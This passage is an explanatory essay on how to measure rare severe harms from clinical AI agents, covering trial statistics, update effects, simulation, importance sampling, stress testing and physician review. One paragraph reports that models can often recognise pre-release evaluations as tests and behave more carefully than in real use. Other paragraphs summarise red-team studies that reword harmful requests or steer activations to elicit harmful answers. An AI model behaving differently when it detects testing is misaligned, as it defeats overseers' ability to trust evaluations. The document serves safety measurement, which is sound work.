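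*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with 18,990 visits to clinicians who did not. The study covered 106 clinicians in 15 clinics. Physicians who rated a sample of 5,666 visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Severe harms, unlike these errors, are too rare to count in a few thousand visits. Staff filed only 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them in the group with the tool, and each group had one death.

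Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. By the rule of three, zero in 20,589 visits gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6,900. However, this calculation treats unnoticed harms as if they had not happened. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients were studied and for how long. At Penda, harms were found mainly through staff reports, and routine follow-up calls reached only 38.5% of patients. Counting only the 7,919 visits followed by a completed call would raise the bound to about 1 in 2,600.

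The reports also show that the cause of a harm depends on whether the tool or the clinician makes the decision. In three of them, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, for example when a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Reviewers could treat these failures as limitations of a safety net, but an agent that prescribed the drug itself would have caused any resulting harm. On the other hand, the reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the tool's warnings. One of the patients who died was an infant with low oxygen levels, and the clinician may never have seen the several red alerts the tool had raised.

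*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, published June 2026) reports a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients in 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the estimate instead favoured the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), but neither result is distinguishable from chance.

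There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none to the tool. With 4,693 patients analysed in the tool's group, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm from the tool is still about 1 in 1,600. Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe in their abstract, but explain in the discussion that the trial could not detect rare severe harms and that finding no difference does not establish equal safety. They report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients. After discussing the cost and logistics, they decided not to extend the trial.

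The absence of harm is also partly due to the clinicians. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged the advice unsafe and inappropriate in 11, and somewhat so in another 31. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 of the 1,000 cases. An agent acting alone would have no clinician to reject bad advice, and neither study tested such an agent. In the search described earlier, Xu and colleagues found no agent that had been tested in a randomised trial of outcomes that matter to patients.

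### Encounters that count for less than one

The rule of three assumes that encounters are independent. In practice, the same clinician, clinic or patient contributes many of them, and these tend to resemble one another. The design effect measures how much information is lost:

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r*

Here m is the number of encounters per cluster and r is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. Researchers divide the total number of encounters by the design effect to get the equivalent number of independent encounters.

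Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies an r of about 0.006. The earlier Penda study had about 360 visits per clinician in the group with the tool. With the same r, its design effect would be about 3.0, so its 20,589 visits would count as about 6,800 independent visits, and the upper bound would rise from 1 in 6,900 to about 1 in 2,300. Even a tiny correlation therefore matters when clusters are large. This adjustment is rough, since r for rare severe harms may differ from r for treatment failures.

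Repeated runs of the same test case are a more extreme form of clustering. A developer can run 300 simulated patients 100 times each and report 30,000 encounters. If the agent either always handles a given patient safely or never does, r is 1 and the 30,000 runs provide only as much information as 300 independent encounters. When r is between 0 and 1, each additional run adds less to the effective sample size, which cannot exceed the number of cases divided by r. For 300 cases with an r of 0.5, the limit is 600 independent encounters.

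An r of 0.5 is realistic. In PhysicianBench, the best agent succeeded on 46% of tasks in one attempt and on 28% in all three of three attempts. These scores imply an r of about 0.5 if the agent's chance of success varies between tasks according to a beta distribution, a common model for such data. The correlation for dangerous errors could be higher or lower. Repeated runs still show whether an agent handles a particular patient reliably, but testers need new patients to learn how many others it would harm.

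Translations and paraphrases raise the same problem. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from several countries tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using 158 tasks in nine languages. A perfect record would support a claim that an agent's failure rate is below about 1 in 53. Counting every language version as a separate task would lower that limit to about 1 in 475, but an agent that misunderstands a task in English may well misunderstand it in French. Larger agent benchmarks exist, but a perfect record on 2,000 separate tasks would still only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 670.

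### When an update restarts the count

A run of cases without harm is evidence only about the version of the agent that handled them. If the developer replaces the foundation model, rewrites the instructions or changes a tool, the new version may behave differently, so strictly speaking the count of cases restarts at zero.

A small service is limited in how rare it can show a harm to be, because the count of encounters restarts whenever the model changes. An agent with 100 encounters a day, on a foundation model that the supplier replaces every six months, completes about 18,250 encounters per version. Even if it never harms anyone, the upper bound on its harm rate cannot fall below about 1 in 6,100 before the next replacement. In general, the lowest achievable bound is 3 divided by the number of encounters between changes.

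Both Penda studies have this problem. Korom and colleagues report that Penda kept improving the tool during the first month, which accounts for 8,201 of the 20,589 visits in the tool's group. Only the remaining 12,388 visits are evidence about the more settled version, and they give a bound of about 1 in 4,100. The randomised trial tested a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and its results appeared about a year later, when hospitals could choose much stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for that time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

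Very large services have the opposite problem. An agent with 92 million encounters a year would complete 30,000 in about three hours, but harms take days or weeks to appear. If a faulty update raised the harm rate to 1 in 1,000 and the first injuries took two weeks to surface, the encounters in those two weeks would eventually harm about 3,500 patients. A company can reduce this risk by giving each update to a small share of patients first, but it then collects evidence more slowly.

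Discarding all the old evidence after a minor change may be too strict. A developer could replay 30,000 past encounters through the new version and compare its decisions with the old ones. If they differ in 30 encounters, physicians can examine those 30. The old evidence still applies to the rest, provided the old decisions were harmless. This works well for a single decision based on a fixed record but poorly for a conversation, because if the new version asks a different question, nobody knows what the patient would have answered.

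### Aircraft, cars and drugs

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. The most critical systems on an airliner are supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not establish such a rate for software. By the rule of three, the test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand.

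Butler and Finelli also examined a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote on the output. Engineers can multiply the versions' failure rates only if the versions fail independently, and proving this would take as much testing as before. The same argument applies to an agent with an AI supervisor. If the agent makes a dangerous error in 1 of 100 encounters and the supervisor misses 1 in 100 dangerous errors in general, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000 only if the supervisor is no worse at spotting the errors this agent tends to make. Two systems built on similar foundation models may well misread the same record in the same way.

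Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that a system that has run for some time without failure has only about an even chance of running for the same time again without failure, if nothing else is known about it. An agent that has completed 30,000 encounters without a severe harm would thus have about a 50% chance of completing another 30,000 without one, and almost no chance of completing 92 million.

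*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it did no worse, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. To show a 20% improvement with 80% power, the same 100 cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before release, and called for other ways to show safety and for rules that adapt as evidence arrives.

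In an email headed *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), Peter Bishop, a software safety specialist, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and they would remain in driverless cars. He estimated that about a million miles would then be enough.

Ten years later there is enough driving to judge both arguments. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That works out to about three crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. With three events the numerator is 7.8, so even the upper bound is less than a seventh of the human rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of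 roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

This is strong evidence, but it has limits that would also matter for a medical agent. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The software also changed over the years of driving, so the miles come from several versions. And as Kalra and Paddock expected, Waymo gathered most of this evidence after it was allowed to carry passengers.

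Bishop's shortcut has held up reasonably well. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and a forecast based on those crashes would have correctly predicted fewer serious ones but underestimated the reduction. The equivalent in medicine would be to count wrong orders and assume that pharmacists and blood tests will keep catching the same share of them. That share could fall, because a pharmacist used to spotting a tired doctor's misplaced decimal point may not notice a plausible order based on another patient's record. Developers can learn a lot from counting errors, but they also need some real data on how often an agent's errors lead to harm.

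Drug regulators have long accepted that trials miss rare reactions. International guidance suggests testing a drug for long-term use on about 1,500 people before approval. By the rule of three, a trial of that size can exclude only reactions more common than 1 in 500. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 of 20,000 patients, the trial has a 93% chance of including no case. The painkiller bromfenac reached the US market in 1997 after trials with no reports of serious liver injury. Its maker withdrew it in 1998, after some patients died of liver failure or needed transplants.

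*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use the rule of three when no case of a reaction occurred in trials. Regulatory guidance also calls for the rule when a reaction is discovered only after approval, because voluntary reports are too incomplete to give a rate. The rule can make a reaction look more common than it is, since a small trial with no cases produces a high upper bound.

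Regulators approve drugs despite this uncertainty because they can keep monitoring them after approval. Drugs are easier to monitor than agents for two reasons. A drug's chemistry stays the same, so every patient who takes it adds to the evidence about the same product. Its worst reactions may also be easy to notice, such as liver failure in a healthy young adult. But if an agent misses a drug interaction and a patient with heart failure dies of a disturbed heart rhythm, the death may look like the natural course of the disease.

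### Using what is already known

Bayesian statisticians object that the rule of three ignores what developers already know about an agent from simulations, earlier versions and similar products. A Bayesian analysis expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible harm rates, and updates it as encounters accumulate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that using prior knowledge is especially valuable when a study has recorded no events.

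In the simplest case, the prior is worth a certain number of earlier clean encounters, b, and the upper bound becomes:

*upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (n + b)*

If earlier evidence is worth 20,000 encounters, a developer needs only about 10,000 new ones to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

The paper also warns that deliberately cautious figures can mislead when they are used in later decisions. After 30,000 encounters without a severe harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 1 in 10,000, or about 9,200 severe harms a year in a service with 92 million encounters. But if every harm rate was equally likely before testing, the average estimate is 1 in 30,000, or about 3,100 a year. A regulator who planned with the higher number might reject an agent that would probably do less harm than current care.

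The weakness of the approach is that its results depend on the prior. Even priors meant to express ignorance give different answers, as the same paper points out. If the prior treats every harm rate as equally likely, ruling out a rate as high as 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without the harm. Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, it takes about 19,200.

Informative priors differ much more. Suppose an agent is either safe, with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, or unsafe, with a rate of 1 in 10,000. Three reviewers start with different estimates of the chance that the agent is unsafe, and each wants to be 95% sure that it is safe.

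| Initial probability that the agent is unsafe | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 8,300 |
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 90% | about 57,100 |

The most sceptical reviewer needs almost seven times as much evidence as the most trusting one. They would all agree after enough encounters, but the prior was meant to reduce the number of encounters needed.

Much therefore depends on where the prior comes from. A developer might have a million clean simulated encounters and propose to count each as a small fraction of a real one. At 1%, the simulations count as 10,000 real encounters and the developer still needs about 20,000 with real patients, while at 3% they count as 30,000 and the developer needs none. Researchers cannot determine the right fraction from the simulations alone. They would have to compare harm rates in simulation with harm rates in practice, for this agent or similar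 ones, and that again takes a large number of real encounters.

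## Testing rare situations on purpose

Most encounters in a random sample are routine, so nearly all the work in a study of 300,000 encounters goes to patients the agent was unlikely to harm. Testers can avoid much of this work by using an enriched test set, which deliberately includes many rare, dangerous cases, either collected or invented. This can cut the number of cases needed by a factor of thousands, but only under conditions that are hard to meet in full.

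### Frequency times mishandling

The harm rate from one kind of dangerous situation is roughly a product:

*harm rate = frequency of the situation × chance that the agent mishandles it*

Suppose 1 in 5,000 renewal requests comes from a patient like the woman on lisinopril, with spironolactone missing from her record, and the agent wrongly renews the prescription in 5% of these cases. It then makes this error in 1 in 100,000 requests. Counting every such error as a severe harm is cautious, since many of these patients would not be harmed.

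Testers can check a situation that arises in only 1 in 5,000 encounters by giving the agent 59 different patients in that situation. If it handles them all correctly, they can say with 95% confidence that it mishandles fewer than 5% of such patients, because an agent that mishandled 5% would have just under a 5% chance of getting all 59 right (0.95 to the 59th power). Errors in this situation would then occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters overall (5% of 1 in 5,000). By the rule of three, testers who draw encounters at random would need about 300,000 without an error to establish the same bound.

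An agent will face many such situations, and their harm rates add up. With 40 equally frequent situations and a mishandling rate bounded at 5% in each, the total harm rate could be as high as 1 in 2,500. To get below 1 in 10,000, testers would have to show that the agent mishandles fewer than 1.25% of these cases on average. That takes 239 cases without an error, drawn in proportion to how often each situation occurs. This is only about six cases per situation, and six correct responses are compatible with a mishandling rate of up to 39% in that situation.

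### What the shortcut assumes

The calculation works if testers know that the situation exists, know how often it occurs, and can produce test cases that resemble the real ones.

Enriched cases give no information about situations that nobody thought to include. The 40 situations above make up 0.8% of encounters. If the agent causes severe harm in 1 of every 5,000 other encounters, its overall harm rate is at least about 1 in 5,000, however well it handles the 40. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 15,000 random encounters.

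The frequency of a situation is easier to establish, because a hospital can count past cases without running the agent. But a search of 50,000 records would find a 1-in-5,000 situation only about ten times, and ten cases are compatible with a true frequency from about 1 in 10,400 to 1 in 2,700. The lisinopril case is harder to count because the record omits the information that makes it dangerous, so the hospital would need pharmacy data or interviews to find these patients. If they made up 1 in 500 requests, the 59 cases without a failure would support an upper bound of only 1 in 10,000 for failures of this kind across all requests.

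Resemblance to real cases is the hardest condition to check. A physician who writes a test case about two interacting drugs will probably name both, whereas a real patient might mention only "a water pill". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues say in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most evaluations before release are unrepresentative and that models can generally recognise them as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would with a patient.

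Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replay real conversations instead. They keep the opening part of conversations that users had with an earlier model and have the new model write the next response. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they tested this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at data from real use. AlgeriaTech reports that the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and occasionally by about 10.

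The method cannot reliably detect behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, or about 1 in 10,000 medical encounters if each contained 20 messages from the agent. Replay also doesn't show how the patient would have replied to the new response.

### Weighting the results

An enriched test set greatly overstates how often an agent fails in practice. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

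*estimated harm rate = (1 ÷ k) × sum of h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x) over all k test cases*

Here h(x) is 1 if the agent fails on case x and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is how often the case occurs in practice, and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test set. Suppose testers run 1,000 cases, half of them with spironolactone missing from the record:

| Kind of case | Share in practice | Share in test set | Weight | Failures | Contribution to harm rate |
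|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone missing | 0.02% | 50% | 0.0004 | 25 of 500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| All others | 99.98% | 50% | 2.0 | 0 of 500 | 0 |

The estimate is 1 in 100,000, as before. But a single failure among the other 500 cases would add 1 in 500, 200 times as much as the 25 failures combined. The estimate is therefore precise about the situation that testers chose to enrich and very uncertain about everything else. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls a related problem under-coverage. If the test distribution rarely includes failures that matter in practice, their weights become extremely large and the estimate can collapse. A kind of case that never appears in the test set adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is in practice.

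Researchers have also applied importance sampling to the randomness in a model's answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely word at each step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

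To avoid so many runs, the researchers altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and reweighted the results to estimate how often the original model would give such answers. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

The same experiments show that the chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. When another model reworded one offensive request 25 times, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst version. These were requests that a model should refuse, and the results may differ for medical questions. Still, 59 test cases written in one style could all miss a failure that a patient would trigger with different phrasing.

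Angell and colleagues needed access to the models' weights, which a hospital renting a commercial model does not have. They tested only single exchanges. For longer conversations, they propose multiplying the probability ratios from all turns and simulating the user's replies, but small differences would compound. If an agent takes 27 steps, the average number of tool calls in PhysicianBench, and the ratio is 2 at each step, the trajectory's weight in the estimate is about 134 million. A few unusual trajectories could then largely determine the result.

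### Searching for failures

When testers don't know which situations are dangerous, they can have software search for them in a simulator. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) describes a method that looks for the most likely path to a failure, and applies that method to a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. The search program controls the random disturbances in the simulation and receives a higher reward for causing a near-collision through likely events than through unlikely ones. For the prescribing agent, the disturbances could be a vague answer, a missing laboratory result or a dropped connection to the pharmacy.

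*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) points out that once testers know the probability of the most likely failure path, they have an upper limit for every other path, though not for all the paths combined. If the most likely path has a probability of 1 in a million and 10,000 others are about as likely, the agent fails in about 1 of 100 encounters. The limit holds only if the search has found the most likely path. A variant of Lee's method looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, and developers could use it to compare a new version of an agent with the old one.

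A search that only tries to break the agent doesn't show how often it fails in normal use, because the search deliberately moves away from normal inputs. Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a series of more common ones. Testers could run simulated encounters, keep the tenth in which the agent's dose is furthest above the recommended one, and generate similar encounters from those. They then repeat the process on the new group. If they do this three times in total and 20% of the final group receive a dangerous dose, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

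In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated how often the models produce extremely long answers and, for ten of them, how often they repeat themselves. The researchers needed as few as 200 runs and no access to the models' internals. But they generated their prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the probabilities are not estimates of what happens in real use.

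The method also needs a measure of how close each encounter came to disaster. This is easier for dosing errors, since a dose can be slightly or greatly too high, but an agent may give little warning before it opens the wrong patient's record. Engineers who test driverless cars already use subset simulation, according to *From Research to Practice* (2026), but those interviewed saw the number of ways scenarios can vary as a key limitation. Conversations with patients can vary in even more ways than traffic.

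### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

An agent that passes a test once may still fail it in 1 of 1,000 runs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures in a much larger set of cases than they have tested. They estimate the probability p that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a risk score:

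*score = −ln(−ln p)*

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer queries. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries go wrong at least 0.1% of the time, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 at least 1% of the time. A line through these two points predicts at least 4.6% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

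In the main experiment, the researchers generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Some errors were large enough to bring the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

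Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular sentence, which can be computed without running the model repeatedly. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues later made similar forecasts from their own estimates and predicted the worst risks among unseen rewordings fairly well.

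The method requires test queries from the same source as later queries. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between the two, and they extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. A clinical developer could also miss rare situations, because a random set of 1,000 encounters has an 82% chance of containing no case of a situation that occurs once in 5,000 encounters. If the agent fails only in that situation, the ten highest scores may not reflect the failure.

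Running 1,000 cases 500 times each would also produce 500,000 simulated encounters, and people or software would have to judge them all. A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still be useful for comparing two versions of an agent or deciding which cases physicians should look at first, but it is poor support for a claim that the harm rate is below 1 in 10,000.

### Patients played by actors and by software

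All these methods need patients who respond to the agent. Medical schools have long trained actors to play patients from a script that gives their symptoms, history and what to reveal only if asked. An actor can hesitate, misunderstand or become upset, but hiring actors for thousands of conversations after every update would be slow and expensive.

Developers therefore increasingly use language models to play patients. Ufonia makes Dora, an agent that phones patients before operations and after procedures such as cataract surgery. AI Engineer's *Shipping AI to a Million Patients Without an A/B Test* (2026) describes how the company tests it. A model called PatBot receives a scenario, such as a patient asking whether Dora is human, and details of the clinical setting, and then talks to Dora. Another model checks the conversation against a list of hazards that clinicians helped write, including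 missed warning signs such as sudden loss of vision.

Ufonia checks whether PatBot did what the scenario required. It also showed members of the public real and simulated conversations and asked them which patient was real. In three of four sets, most people chose the simulated one. This suggests that PatBot's conversations sound plausible, but four sets are very few. A simulated patient can also sound real and still reveal symptoms more readily than real patients do.

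The model that judges the conversations detected 99.9% of hazards in a test on 240 artificial transcripts, 160 of which contained a hazard. Even if it had detected the hazard in all 160, its true miss rate could be as high as 1.9%, and it may do worse on hazards that the test didn't include.

A simulated patient's information comes only from its script and its model, so it can't reveal an unexpected prescription from another clinic unless someone has thought of that possibility. It also can't show delayed physical effects, such as a rise in potassium two weeks later. Simulations conducted in text also miss hazards of spoken conversation. A patient might interrupt Dora halfway through safety advice and never hear the rest, or Dora might mistake a murmured "mm-hm" for a reason to stop. Ufonia now simulates such interruptions.

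Once an agent does well in simulation, Ufonia tests it with users, then with real patients under clinicians' supervision, and only then gives it more independence. Google has tested its diagnostic agent, AMIE, with real patients under supervision at a primary care clinic. Google Research reports that supervisors did not have to stop any of the conversations. Supervised studies like this can reveal problems that simulation missed, but they are usually too small to reveal rare ones.

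### Hippocratic AI's 307,000 test calls

The largest published exercise of this kind comes from Hippocratic AI, a company whose agents phone patients about things like follow-up care, screening and medication. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports 306,965 test calls by 6,527 American clinicians (6,294 nurses and 233 physicians). All the figures are the company's own. The clinicians talked to the agent as if they were patients and flagged anything that worried them. Specially trained nurses then reviewed the flagged calls and rated their severity, and physicians decided the complex cases.

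The company sorts advice by the harm it could have caused. Its agent, Polaris, improved with each version:

| Advice | Polaris 1.0 | Polaris 2.0 | Polaris 3.0 | Polaris 4.0 | Human clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93.23% | 98.75% | 99.38% | 99.90% | 81.16% |
| Wrong but harmless | 4.55% | 1.02% | 0.55% | 0.10% | 14.72% |
| Could cause minor harm | 1.83% | 0.13% | 0.07% | 0.00% | 4.12% |
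| Could cause severe harm | 0.32% | 0.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Could cause death | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The abstract of the company's 2025 preprint, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, gives a different figure for Polaris 1.0's correct advice, 96.79% rather than 93.23%. Human clinicians also score 0.00% for severe harm, the measure that matters most, so the table doesn't show that the agent is safer than they are on that measure.

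The 306,965 calls were spread over several versions, and the early ones made severe errors, so dividing 3 by 306,965 does not show that the rate of severe errors is below about 1 in 100,000. For the final version in the study, Mukherjee and colleagues report 99.58% correct advice, with a 95% interval from 99.53% to 99.63%. An interval of that width implies very roughly 50,000 to 65,000 calls. If none of them contained a severe error, the upper bound on the rate is between about 1 in 17,000 and 1 in 22,000. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the 10 million real calls that the company reports would include 500 with a severe error. The bound would be higher if "0.00%" is rounded, since two severe errors in 50,000 calls would also appear as 0.00%.

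That is far more evidence than most developers have, but it applies only to calls like the ones the clinicians made. Those calls covered both routine matters and emergencies, and nobody can weight the results to reflect real use without knowing how common each was in the tests and is among real patients. Nurses playing patients may also describe symptoms more clearly than patients do. The specialist reviewers saw only calls that the first clinician had flagged, so any error the first clinician missed counts as correct advice.

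A low error rate across all calls can also hide a high error rate in the few calls that matter. Mukherjee and colleagues report that Polaris 4 passed 0.77% of calls to a human and made escalation errors at a rate of 0.07%. If the second figure is also a share of all calls and every error was a missed escalation, the agent missed about 1 in 12 of the calls that needed a human. The company classifies all these errors as harmless, and some may have been unnecessary escalations. The error rate among calls that needed a human would be more informative than either figure.

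Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust* states that the company's agents do not diagnose or prescribe, and do not handle hospice care, mental health disorders or children under two. The results therefore provide little evidence about an agent with a different intended use, such as adjusting heart medicines.

Hippocratic AI has since done much more testing. Its *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare* reports more than 775,000 test calls, 323 million patient interactions and no incidents of harm. The claim of no harm depends on how thoroughly the company looks for harm after a call. Bhimani (2025) reports in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* that over 95% of patient calls run on "auto-pilot", so there is usually no clinician listening who might notice a mistake.

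### Benchmarks of severe harm

Several public tests now focus on severe harm instead of average accuracy. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most detailed one, NOHARM, which the researchers have since expanded. It has 100 cases, each with ten variants, based on real questions that primary care doctors asked specialists at Stanford. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, so the benchmark can penalise a model for recommending something dangerous or leaving out something essential.

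Across 24 language models and clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an urgent test, so a tester who looks only for dangerous recommendations would miss most severe errors. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice.

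These percentages don't show how often an agent would cause harm in practice, because physicians selected the cases from 4,356 consultations for their detail and clinical importance, and nobody knows how often comparable cases would reach a particular agent. The automatic grader was also strict, and often counted an action as omitted when the model had only implied it. But an error counted as severe only if all three specialists rated it so.

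NOHARM is also small for this purpose. Its variants are not independent of the original cases, so it effectively has closer to 100 cases than 1,100. Even a system that made no severe errors in 100 cases could have a true severe error rate of up to 3% on such cases. The variants are still useful for checking how sensitive a system is to irrelevant details. Every model did worse on the variants, even though specialists had confirmed that the changes should not affect the recommendations.

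*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Simulated users with different levels of risk talked to chatbots, and GPT-4o rated the 90 conversations on five aspects of safety. Of the 450 ratings, 21.8% indicated high potential for harm. The most common failure, which occurred in half of the conversations, was that the chatbot didn't confirm whether the user had suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Clinicians varied in how realistic they found the simulated users, and the results come from an early version of the test.

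GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the clinicians' consensus (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), and NOHARM's grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Both graders worked from specific criteria, such as whether a response recommended a particular action. Models do much worse when they give general scores. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which used a panel of models to score 2,849 medical answers, cites a study in which different models' absolute scores agreed barely better than chance (0.042 on a similar scale).

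## Physician review as the measure of safety: Utah's prescription pilots

Counting a medical agent's failures usually depends on a physician reading what the agent did and judging whether it was right. But physicians overlook some errors and object to some sound decisions, and when the agent rarely errs, these mistakes can outnumber the agent's. This matters in Utah because agreement with physicians is the main test that prescribing agents must pass before they can send prescriptions without prior approval.

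### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags. Specificity is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer leaves alone. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous error in 1 of 1,000 renewals, and its reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 renewals, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
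|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct renewals | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All renewals | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Reviewers flag about 1.1% of renewals, roughly eleven times the true error rate, and only 7% of the flags are real errors. If evaluators know the reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, they can work back to the true rate:

*p = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

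The numerator subtracts false alarms, and dividing by the denominator corrects for missed errors. Here the formula gives (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), which is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

The correction works only if evaluators know the reviewers' specificity precisely. With the same number of flags, a specificity of 99.2% would imply a true error rate of 3.5 in 1,000, while 98.9% would imply a negative error rate, which is impossible. To measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, evaluators would need to show reviewers about 38,000 correct renewals, and someone would first have to establish that those renewals were correct.

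Investigating every flagged case thoroughly is more practical. It removes most of the false alarms but does not find the 20 errors that nobody flagged. When reviewers find no errors, evaluators can allow for missed ones by dividing the usual upper bound on the error rate by the reviewers' sensitivity, the share of errors they catch. For 250 renewals with no errors found, the bound is 1.2% if reviewers catch every error, 1.5% if they catch 80% and 2.4% if they catch half.

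Evaluators can estimate reviewers' sensitivity by planting known errors among the cases. If reviewers catch 48 of 60 planted errors, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 89%. However, reviewers may be worse at noticing errors that nobody thought to plant.

### When physicians disagree

A second physician can help, but the result depends on how evaluators combine the two opinions. If two physicians with the same sensitivity and specificity make their mistakes independently, the 100,000 renewals would give:

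| What counts as an error | Real errors caught (of 100) | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One physician objects | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| Either of two objects | 96 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Both object | 64 | 10 | 86% |

Requiring both physicians to object makes each flag much more likely to be correct, but it misses 36 of the 100 real errors. The physicians' judgments are also not fully independent, because they have similar training and read the same record. A second physician will therefore catch fewer of the first one's misses than the table suggests.

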